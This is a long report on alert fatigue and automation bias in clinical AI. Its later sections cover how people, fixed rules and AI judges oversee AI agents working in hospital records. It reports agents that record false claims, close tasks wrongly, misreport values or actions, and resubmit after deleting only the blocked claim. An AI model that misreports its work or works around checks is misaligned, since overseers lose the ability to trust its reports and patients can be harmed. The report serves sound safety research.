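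Clinicians are right to override a useless alert. In the same review, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are bad or that clinicians are overriding good ones, and someone has to read the records to find out which.

Two studies that reviewed the alerts themselves came to opposite results. One of them, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 alerts of 20 types that physicians often overrode and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Physicians had not overridden 182 of the 382, and at least 154 of those were irrelevant, so an alert that a physician accepts is not necessarily useful.

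*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that need care in patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the warnings, and reviewers considered only 29.4% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Prescribers who had received more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5%, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. This looks like alert fatigue, but frequent prescribers of these drugs may also be more confident about using them.

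Clinicians who override an alert may still have a sensible plan. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that primary care doctors overrode an alert on treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 59.6% of the time. In 88% of those overrides, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, but that doesn't show whether they did.

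The override rate is just as ambiguous for AI findings. At Gustave Roussy, about 35 of every 100 lung-clot alerts were correct, so a perfect reader would dismiss 65. A reader who dismissed 65 at random would have the same override rate but miss about 23 real clots. Inbox messages are even harder to judge, because a doctor can leave one unopened and no override is recorded. The hospital then has to check whether the patient had the test.

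### Radiologists who stopped trusting a brain-scan tool

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 US radiologists who read scans remotely, about software that marks suspected bleeding in the brain. Of all 65 radiologists, 33.8% agreed that the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits, 18.5% thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 10.8% said the tool saved them time. Among the specialists in brain imaging, just over half agreed that the extra time outweighed the benefits.

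More worryingly, only two of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the software when it disagreed with them, while half trusted it when it agreed. A radiologist who has overlooked a small bleed needs the alert, but it will conflict with her own reading. Distrust may not stop her from looking again, however. About a third of the radiologists said the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift.

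Only 32.3% of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues agreed that the software correctly identified most bleeds. Commercial products of this type detected about 90% of bleeds in the studies that Alhasan and colleagues pooled. This product may have done worse in everyday use, or frequent false alerts may have made the radiologists trust its true alerts less. The survey can't show which, because it collected opinions and did not measure what anyone did after an alert. Del Gaizo and colleagues also counted "neutral" answers as not agreeing, so the other two-thirds did not necessarily think the tool was worth the time.

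Implanted heart monitors have caused similar trouble for longer. These small recorders sit under the skin and send heart rhythms to a clinic, often for years. El-Medany and colleagues report that implanted heart devices generate a substantial number of alerts, and that the recorders account for a disproportionate share of transmissions although they are a minority of the devices. False alerts are common, because extra heartbeats, electrical noise or a lost signal can look like a dangerous rhythm. Clinics that monitor implanted devices have staff to handle these alerts, but a primary care practice that starts to receive AI-ECG findings usually has no staff for this work.

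*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors on hospital wards. In some of them, nurses ignored or deliberately disabled alarms. Thirty of the studies reported mainly negative effects, and 14 reported mainly positive ones. Low alert fatigue isn't always a good sign. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported none, because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

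### An AI stethoscope that clinicians put away

TRICORDER, a trial in UK general practice, shows how quickly clinicians can stop using a tool that adds to their work. The tool is a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple ECG, which AI software checks for signs of a weak heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomized 205 practices either to receive the stethoscopes and training or to work as usual.

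Over 12 months, practices with AI stethoscopes diagnosed no more heart failure than the control group, at 0.94 times its rate (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Clinicians rarely used the device, with 972 users recording 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. After a year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Pillay's commentary on the trial, *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, adds that five practices made 34% of all recordings.

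Among patients whom clinicians examined with the stethoscope, heart failure diagnoses were 2.33 times as common as among similar patients in the control group. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley warns in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomized, because clinicians chose whom to examine. It depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups. It also covered only about half of the examined patients, because the team couldn't link the records of the rest.

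The researchers blame the decline on the device adding steps to routine care and connecting poorly to the practices' record systems, as Kelshiker explains in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. Wrong results may also have discouraged clinicians, though nothing published shows this. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the people whom the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it.

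The clinicians were not sent alerts, so this is not alert fatigue in the usual sense. The trial's published design, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let them decide when to use the stethoscope. An AI-ECG that runs automatically on every tracing does not depend on that decision, but doctors may still not act on the findings it sends them through the record system. Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, where he says uptake was nearly complete, but this was true only of the delivery of results, and just half of the flagged patients had the recommended echocardiogram.

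### How 2% becomes 10,000

Suppose a large health system does 100,000 chest CTs a year and runs five algorithms on every scan, looking for example for lung clots, calcium in the heart's arteries, lung nodules, a widened aorta and spinal fractures. Each gives a false alert on 2% of scans:

100,000 scans × 5 algorithms × 0.02 = 10,000 false alerts a year

If five algorithms each raised a false alert on 2% of scans, and their errors were independent, a radiologist would see at least one false alert on 9.6% of scans (1 − 0.98⁵), even though each algorithm seems reliable on its own. The figure would be slightly lower if the 2% applied only to patients without the condition, and much lower if some algorithms ran on only some of the scans.

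The amount of work false alerts create depends on who receives them. A radiologist already has the scan open and might need one minute to dismiss a false finding. A primary care doctor might need ten, because they have to open the record, read the report and perhaps phone someone. A navigator who handles alerts all day might need five. These times are guesses, and a hospital should measure its own.

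| Who receives the alerts | False alerts per person per year | Minutes per alert | Hours per person | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 radiologists | 500 | 1 | 8 | 167 |
| 200 primary care doctors | 50 | 10 | 8 | 1,667 |
| 2 navigators | 5,000 | 5 | 417 | 833 |

Sending the alerts to primary care takes roughly one full-time job's worth of hours, ten times as many as sending them to radiologists. This looks harmless because each doctor gets only one false alert a week, and it doesn't appear in any budget because the work is spread over 200 people.

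Fifty extra alerts a year would also add little to the 5,000 or so that a clinician in Ancker's study already received. But the AI's true findings would arrive among thousands of messages that doctors have learned to dismiss.

The false-alert rate makes the biggest difference. The lung-clot software tested in London gave false alerts on about 0.2% of scans without a clot. If all five algorithms did as well, the total would be about 1,000 a year instead of 10,000.

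### Why one successful alert says little about the twentieth

The successful ALERT and DETECT AS trials each added only one kind of message, for about three patients per clinician. A doctor who gets three accurate messages about a serious disease during a trial has no reason to tire of them. The trials can't show how the same doctor would respond to messages from 20 programs.

A trial of a single alert also doesn't measure how that alert affects responses to the others. Suppose a hospital has 19 kinds of alert, each of which sends 100 useful messages a year, and clinicians act on 40% of these messages, or 760. The hospital adds a twentieth kind, also with 100 useful messages, and the extra load lowers the response to all of them to 38%. Clinicians now act on 38% of 2,000 messages, which is still 760, so the new alert has achieved nothing overall. If the response fell to 37%, the alert would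 have done harm. Yet a trial that compared patients with and without the twentieth alert would show a benefit, because 38 patients got care they might otherwise have missed.

Nobody knows how large this effect is for AI findings. The numbers here are invented, and studies of alert volume conflict, so a rare and accurate alert may have almost no effect on how clinicians respond to other alerts. A hospital can measure the effect by tracking responses to its existing alerts when it switches on a new one.

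Tools that people have to open themselves can also fall out of use when a trial ends, because the trial itself kept people using them. *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing* describes software that helped family doctors decide when patients could stop taking a stomach-acid drug. Most of the doctors stopped using it after the study ended. Some had technical trouble or no time, but others had already learned what they could from it, so falling use does not always mean that a tool has failed.

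### What the remedies cost

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alerts, but the software then misses more patients. In the example of 100,000 scans, suppose each of the five conditions affects 1% of patients, or 5,000 cases in total. If a higher threshold halved the false alerts, staff would receive 5,000 fewer. If it also lowered sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the software would miss another 250 cases. That trade-off may be acceptable for mild calcium, but it probably isn't for lung clots.

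Hospitals can instead run the software on fewer people. The TRICORDER researchers now advise using the stethoscope only for patients with symptoms, and Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation suggests in Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that doctors target people at higher risk. Targeting raises the PPV but gives up the main attraction of an AI-ECG, which is finding people like Samuel whose disease nobody suspects.

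Ancker and colleagues suggest suppressing repeated alerts, which suits AI on scans well. Ruth's calcium will still be there on her next chest CT, and the software will flag it again. But repeats have some value, since clinicians in New York who had overridden a reminder once still accepted about 12% of its later repeats. It would be safer to silence an alert only when somebody has dealt with the finding, not merely seen it, so the software needs a way to distinguish the two.

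Some alerts need to be fixed more than suppressed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new inpatient's home medications that appears too early if the physician opens the list before the pharmacists have done their part. Fixing such faults harms nobody, but it takes skilled staff, and the gain may be modest. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before their hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterward.

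Grouping messages into a weekly list spares doctors many interruptions, but it delays each finding by up to a week, or three and a half days on average. That delay hardly matters for Ruth, but a patient with a lung clot could die in that time. A hospital that groups messages has to separate out the urgent findings first, and some of them will be put in the weekly list by mistake.

A navigator like the one at Griffin Health can remove false and outdated findings before any doctor sees them. El-Medany and colleagues report that in clinics for implanted heart devices, workload falls when somebody filters and ranks the alerts first and when staff have agreed on how to handle each type. But the hospital has to pay the navigator's salary, and navigators can tire of false alerts too. In the example with two navigators, each would face 20 false alerts every working day.

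Stroke software often alerts a whole team in case one person is away. For less urgent findings, each recipient may assume that another will act. Some of the doctors who overrode the blood-pressure alert wrote that the decision belonged to another physician. Copying also adds to the load, since 10,000 alerts sent to three people each make 30,000 messages. Naming one person as responsible and telling the others that the message is only for their information solves part of the problem.

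Software can also learn which alerts a doctor tends to ignore and stop showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this among several proposals that have worked at single sites, along with ranking alerts by severity and asking doctors to justify an override. This one seems the riskiest, because it could hide alerts that doctors are wrong to ignore. Prescribers ignored most of the kidney warnings, so the software would have learned to hide them, but reviewers thought most of the overrides they sampled were mistakes.

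### Does automating the next step help?

If doctors are tired of alerts, a hospital could have software order Samuel's echocardiogram automatically instead of relying on his doctor to respond to an alert. This option deserves serious consideration because an automatic order would probably have reached many of the flagged patients in EAGLE who did not get the test.

Automatic orders add to the number of echocardiograms that staff must perform. If an AI-ECG flags 1,000 patients a year, 40% of them correctly, and doctors order an echocardiogram for half, ordering one automatically for every flagged patient would add 500 tests. Up to 200 of these would find a weak heart, though probably fewer, because doctors tend to order the test for the patients who worry them most. The other 300 or more would be normal.

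At 45 minutes each, the additional tests take 375 hours. If a doctor needs two minutes to deal with an alert, the hospital saves only 33 hours of doctors' time. The tests may well be worthwhile for the patients whose weak hearts they find, but they increase the hospital's total work. If the echocardiography lab is already full, two more requests every working day will lengthen the queue for patients whose doctors referred them for breathlessness.

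The staff who receive the referrals can also develop alert fatigue. A cardiology clinic that keeps seeing patients with normal hearts referred by the same program will learn to give its referrals low priority, including the correct ones. The cardiologist then ignores a finding that the primary care doctor would have ignored as an alert, but the patient may now believe that somebody is taking care of it.

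Automation relieves alert fatigue when it finishes a task instead of passing it on. Software that checks whether a patient has already seen a cardiologist, and cancels the alert if so, saves work. Automatically ordering an echocardiogram can also save work if the lab has free appointments and there is a clear rule for closing the case after a normal result. Without such a rule, every echocardiogram report goes back to the doctors' inboxes.

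## Can a clinician's approval or a software check stop a wrong action?

When software drafts a referral for Ruth or an echocardiogram order for Samuel, a hospital can require a clinician to approve it or have other software check it before it takes effect. Clinicians stop some wrong actions, but in several experiments they accepted most of the errors researchers showed them. Software checks work well when an action contradicts the patient's record, but much less well when the record itself is misleading.

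### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine instead of looking for oneself. A clinician may accept a wrong output, for example by signing a referral for calcium that isn't there. She may also miss a finding because the software did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how often people accept wrong output. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

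| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An AI that errs on 30% of cases would be unusual in a hospital. It is hard to say whether a more accurate AI would mislead readers less, because readers who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

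AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports a University of Nottingham study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less intently with AI, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the drop in sensitivity, so the readers probably looked at many of the cancers they missed and took the lack of an AI prompt as reassurance.

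False prompts did no such damage in the Nottingham study. On healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity was higher with AI (39%) than without it (21%). The researchers therefore advise vendors to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. This advice makes sense when a radiologist reads every image anyway, but not when each prompt automatically triggers a referral.

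False prompts did mislead other readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* covers nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction matches the mammogram experiment.

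Wrong AI advice can also do only modest damage. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). On those figures, AI advice would help on average even if it were wrong more often than right. That is a good argument for showing clinicians the AI's output, but it doesn't establish that they can act as a safety check, because that depends only on how they respond when the AI is wrong.

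### Hearts and ECGs

Physicians have reviewed computer readings of ECGs for decades, and they often change them. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* found that physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated reports. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The study did not assess whether the changes were right.

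*Black Box Warning* cites an older study of wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of them, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians caught the other three-quarters, a better result than in the mammogram experiments, but a trained reader can see atrial fibrillation on the ECG tracing, unlike a weak heart.

A hospital may also hope that clinicians will notice if its AI starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and for each they saw a recommendation from an AI that the researchers had described as 96% accurate. The AI was actually right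 on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They evidently resisted many wrong recommendations, because copying the AI in the last block would have scored zero. But they would have done better without it. Unaided accuracy did not decline in the group that judged each sound before seeing the recommendation.

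Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. A doctor who approves two or three AI findings a week would have even less chance of noticing a decline. The hospital can notice it more easily by pooling all its doctors' results.

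### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A clinician can agree with a wrong AI output without being influenced by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

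In 81 of the 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In only 12 had the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to match the AI's error, so automation bias explains few of these errors. The rest came from samples that were difficult for both, and telling pathologists to be more sceptical of AI would do little to prevent them. With AI assistance, pathologists also changed 477 wrong diagnoses to right ones, so it clearly helped overall, but they caught fewer than a quarter of the AI's errors.

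Reviewers sometimes defer less to software than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI's cut-off produced more false alarms for the second readers to correct.

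### Signing a draft

In most of these experiments, people judged a finding. An approval step often requires them to accept an action, which they may do less carefully. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents who were shown a wrong AI risk estimate rated breast images and then chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The opposite, a wrong rating with the right management, happened in only 4.3%.

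This matters for chains like UTMB's, where a person confirms the calcium score and risk tier and the message then goes out automatically. The person who confirms that Ruth has calcium hasn't decided whether she needs a cardiologist, so a hospital that wants both judgments has to ask that person for each one.

The closest test of "draft for signature" involves replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to invented patient messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the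 drafts safe to use.

Physicians might take more care with real patients than they did in the exercise, but they would also have less time, and a fluent draft gives no sign of where the error is. The exercise is a reasonable warning for Samuel's case, where the doctor would see a tidy order with a plausible reason and a place to sign.

### Checking an agent's steps

An agent's mistake may be hidden in one of dozens of steps, so developers often show users a log of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and the agent carried out everyday tasks on the web. The tasks were not medical, but finding one bad step in a long log is the same problem.

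In the first study, participants worked alongside the agent and could correct it at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. Similarly, in PhysicianBench, the agent's note listed an order that the agent had never created.

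Some participants had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long log with one of three summaries and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart showed mostly the plan, which can look sensible even when a step was carried out badly.

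The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display built around the checklist. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, but the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 against 3.6. A hospital could easily mistake the new display for a safer one because its staff would work faster and feel more confident in their decisions.

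### How much a reviewer's catch rate matters

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. The table compares no review with a clinician who reviews every action and catches 30% or 60% of the wrong ones. Both rates are realistic, since physicians caught about a third of the faulty patient messages and the technology workers caught just over half of the agent's wrong answers.

| | No review | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 60% |
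|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Share of completed actions that are wrong | 5.0% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

At two minutes per action, the review takes 33 hours of a clinician's time. That is just over two hours for each wrong action stopped at the lower rate, and just over one hour at the higher rate. Two hours is little time to spend preventing a needless catheter procedure, but a lot to spend preventing a needless letter.

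These figures also leave out correct actions that reviewers refuse. If reviewers refused 2% of the 950 correct actions, 19 patients would miss a test or referral they needed. At the 30% rate, reviewers would then stop more correct actions than wrong ones. Correct drafts left unsigned would add to the 19.

Improving the software can prevent more wrong actions than improving the reviewers. If the system proposed 20 wrong actions per 1,000 instead of 50, only 20 would go through even with no review, the same number that get past the good reviewers in the table. Fewer errors can also make review less effective, because a reviewer would have to read 50 drafts on average to find one error, and people who almost never find errors tend to stop looking for them.

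### What helps reviewers

Reviewers need to see the scan or ECG next to the draft. Ruth's doctor can check a referral much faster if the calcium is marked on an image beside it. The website OwnYourAI reproduces the abstract of an ECG experiment in which marking the relevant part of the tracing improved diagnosis more than any other type of support. But access to the source is not enough, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the images and still followed wrong suggestions.

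In one study, explanations from the AI did little to help clinicians overcome its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also gave explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When reviewing Samuel's draft, the doctor would find the ECG less useful than his symptoms, the date and result of his last echocardiogram, and how often the AI-ECG's positive results are correct. That information would let her judge whether the test is reasonable, which is the only thing she can approve.

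Having people make a judgment before they see the AI's answer is a popular idea with mixed results. In the heart-sound experiment, it did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block the group that judged first did worse (52% against 65%). However, the researchers had mismatched the sound and picture in that block, which may have confused people in ways that a real malfunction would not. In the ECG experiment, clinicians who read the tracing first and then got support were the fastest and the most satisfied. Judging first also gives the hospital a record of what its clinicians thought before the AI influenced them, which it needs to tell whether they are checking the software's answers or copying them.

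With more time, clinicians may make smaller errors, but an AI may mislead them just as often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a clinical cut-off 67 times, and 38 of those moves turned a right answer into a wrong one. These changes from right to wrong occurred in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

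Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. There is little direct evidence on this, but several participants in the first web study wanted choices other than accepting or rejecting what the agent proposed. If signing takes one click and refusing takes a phone call and a written justification, busy clinicians will sign. A button that returns the draft with a question would make it easier for them to act on doubts. The residents who rated an image correctly and then followed the AI's estimate already had the right answer, so more information would probably not have helped them. They may have needed to know that overruling the AI was part of their job.

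Warnings about particular outputs look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw a note on the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light can only warn about errors that the other models detect, so it adds little when all the models make the same mistake.

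Software can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 63% of a set of cases correctly on their own, 53% when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and 62% when the software withheld them. But withholding answers led clinicians to miss disease in more patients, perhaps because they took the lack of an answer to mean that nothing was wrong. The software should therefore state that it has withheld a result, and clinicians should understand that this is not a negative finding.

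### A test of software checks in Berlin

Software can check every action without getting tired, and hospitals could run these checks just before an agent writes to the record. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested this approach at the Charité hospital in Berlin using invented patients. Six agents did three kinds of paperwork: recording who had been told about a finding, preparing notes for a meeting on a patient's cancer treatment, and updating records of whether recommended follow-up had taken place.

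The researchers wrote 48 scenarios. For 43 of them, they added a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked through all 91 versions at three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 attempts:

1. With permissions only, the system checked basic matters such as whether the agent had access and whether the patient existed.
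2. With fixed rules, it also applied 11 tests, for example whether a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right patient and examination, and whether a phone call that the agent reported was on record.
3. With rules plus an AI checker, a second language model compared the proposed entry with the documents and blocked it if they did not support it.

The agent could revise a blocked action up to twice. The main outcome was a high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect a patient's care, such as recording the wrong side of the body.

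| Protection | Attempts with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 0 | – |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 64% |
| Rules plus AI checker | 13.2% | 595 | 68% |

Together, the two checks prevented about a third of the high-severity errors. The rules alone may have had no effect, because the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 6.1 percentage points to an increase of 0.5. The choice of agent made a bigger difference than the checks. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%.

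In one scenario, the rules worked as intended. A CT scan had unexpectedly found a large lung clot, and no record showed that anyone had told the patient's doctors. An X-ray report from the day before mentioned a phone call about fluid around the lung. The agent listed the fluid as "communicated" in its summary of the CT, which could have led readers to think someone had already passed on the CT's findings. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray was a different examination. The agent then removed the entry and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot.

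About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but these did not lower the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly, because the agents could revise and try again. In one case, though, the checks wrongly blocked an agent's summary four times, and the agent never saved it. If a hospital sent each block to a person instead, the unnecessary blocks would create much more work for staff. With both checks, the agents had 404 unnecessary blocks in 546 attempts, and the drop in the error rate equals about 34 fewer attempts with a high-severity error. Staff would therefore review roughly 12 unnecessary blocks for each attempt kept free of such an error, which would soon cause the same fatigue as other false alerts.

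Half of the unnecessary blocks at the fixed-rules level came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about status that the researchers had not written a test for. A hospital could reduce these blocks by writing more tests. Another cause, the rarity of errors, is harder to remove. When an agent makes few errors, most blocks of its actions will be false, for the same reason that most alerts for a rare disease are false. The rules blocked 35 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's actions, and only four of those were wrong.

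Fifty-five percent of the high-severity errors arose when the agent reported that the task was complete. Often it should first have asked a radiologist to settle a contradiction or made sure that somebody passed on an urgent finding. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that a person should confirm before the agent closes a task. That seems a good use of limited review time, since nobody has a reason to reopen a wrongly closed case.

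### Why rules let false statements through

A rule can test whether a statement has a proper source, but not whether the source is right. The letter that puts the collapsed lung on the wrong side is real, current and about the right patient, so an agent that copies the wrong side from it and cites it correctly can pass every such test. Similarly, an order that gives Samuel's diagnosis as "heart failure" can have a valid code, the correct patient number and a genuine ECG attached, even though his heart is normal.

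The agents usually made these mistakes after reading the false information and accepting it, rather than by overlooking something. They opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, and the rate was the same whether or not a high-severity error followed. When they wrote a false statement, they cited that document as the source 58% of the time.

The AI checker was supposed to catch such errors, since it could read every document the agents could. It caught some, but 17.4% of attempts with a misleading document still ended in a high-severity error. About a quarter of the attempts with at least one justified block still had a high-severity error, for example because the agent deleted only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

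A stronger checker did not reduce errors when the researchers replaced their small local model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. The failures also clustered in the same scenarios. With permissions only, 21 of the 48 scenarios produced no high-severity error with any agent, while three produced one with all six. The same false statements evidently mislead agents from different companies, so a second agent is a weaker check than it appears.

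It may work better to flag any conflict between two documents and have a person decide, as Eminovic and colleagues propose. A radiologist who sees "left" in the letter and "right" in the department's report can check the image to see which is correct.

The Charité results come from text-only German records and can't show how often agents would make such errors in a real hospital. The checks showed no clear benefit for any single agent, so the main result depends on pooling all six. A Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which might have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage, although three radiologists revised the drafts.

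### What an AI judge needs to see

A different experiment had much better results. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct records of tasks in a simulated EHR, such as ordering potassium for a patient with low blood potassium, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. Six language models judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

A judge that flags every record would catch every error but be useless. Ghafouri therefore scored judges by the share of faulty records they flagged minus the share of correct records they flagged. A judge that flags 90% of faulty records and 60% of correct ones scores 0.30. A judge that can't distinguish faulty records from correct ones scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

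| What the judges saw | Score if the error left the final answer unchanged | Score if it changed the answer | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the EHR's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges' failure in the first row was partly unavoidable. If an agent reports "potassium ordered" whether or not it checked the blood test, nobody can tell from the report which it did. But the judges also failed when the error did change the answer, because they didn't have the EHR's responses to compare it with. Those responses showed the actual blood test result and what the agent had actually requested.

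The agent's reasoning did not help the judges and made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. People in the web studies also often trusted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. An agent's account of its own work is poor evidence that the work is right, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

Ghafouri also compared the judges with a program of fixed rules that could consult the full record. The rules and the judges missed different errors:

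| Inserted error | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by most AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Action that ignores a test result | 100% | 85% |
| Required blood test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |

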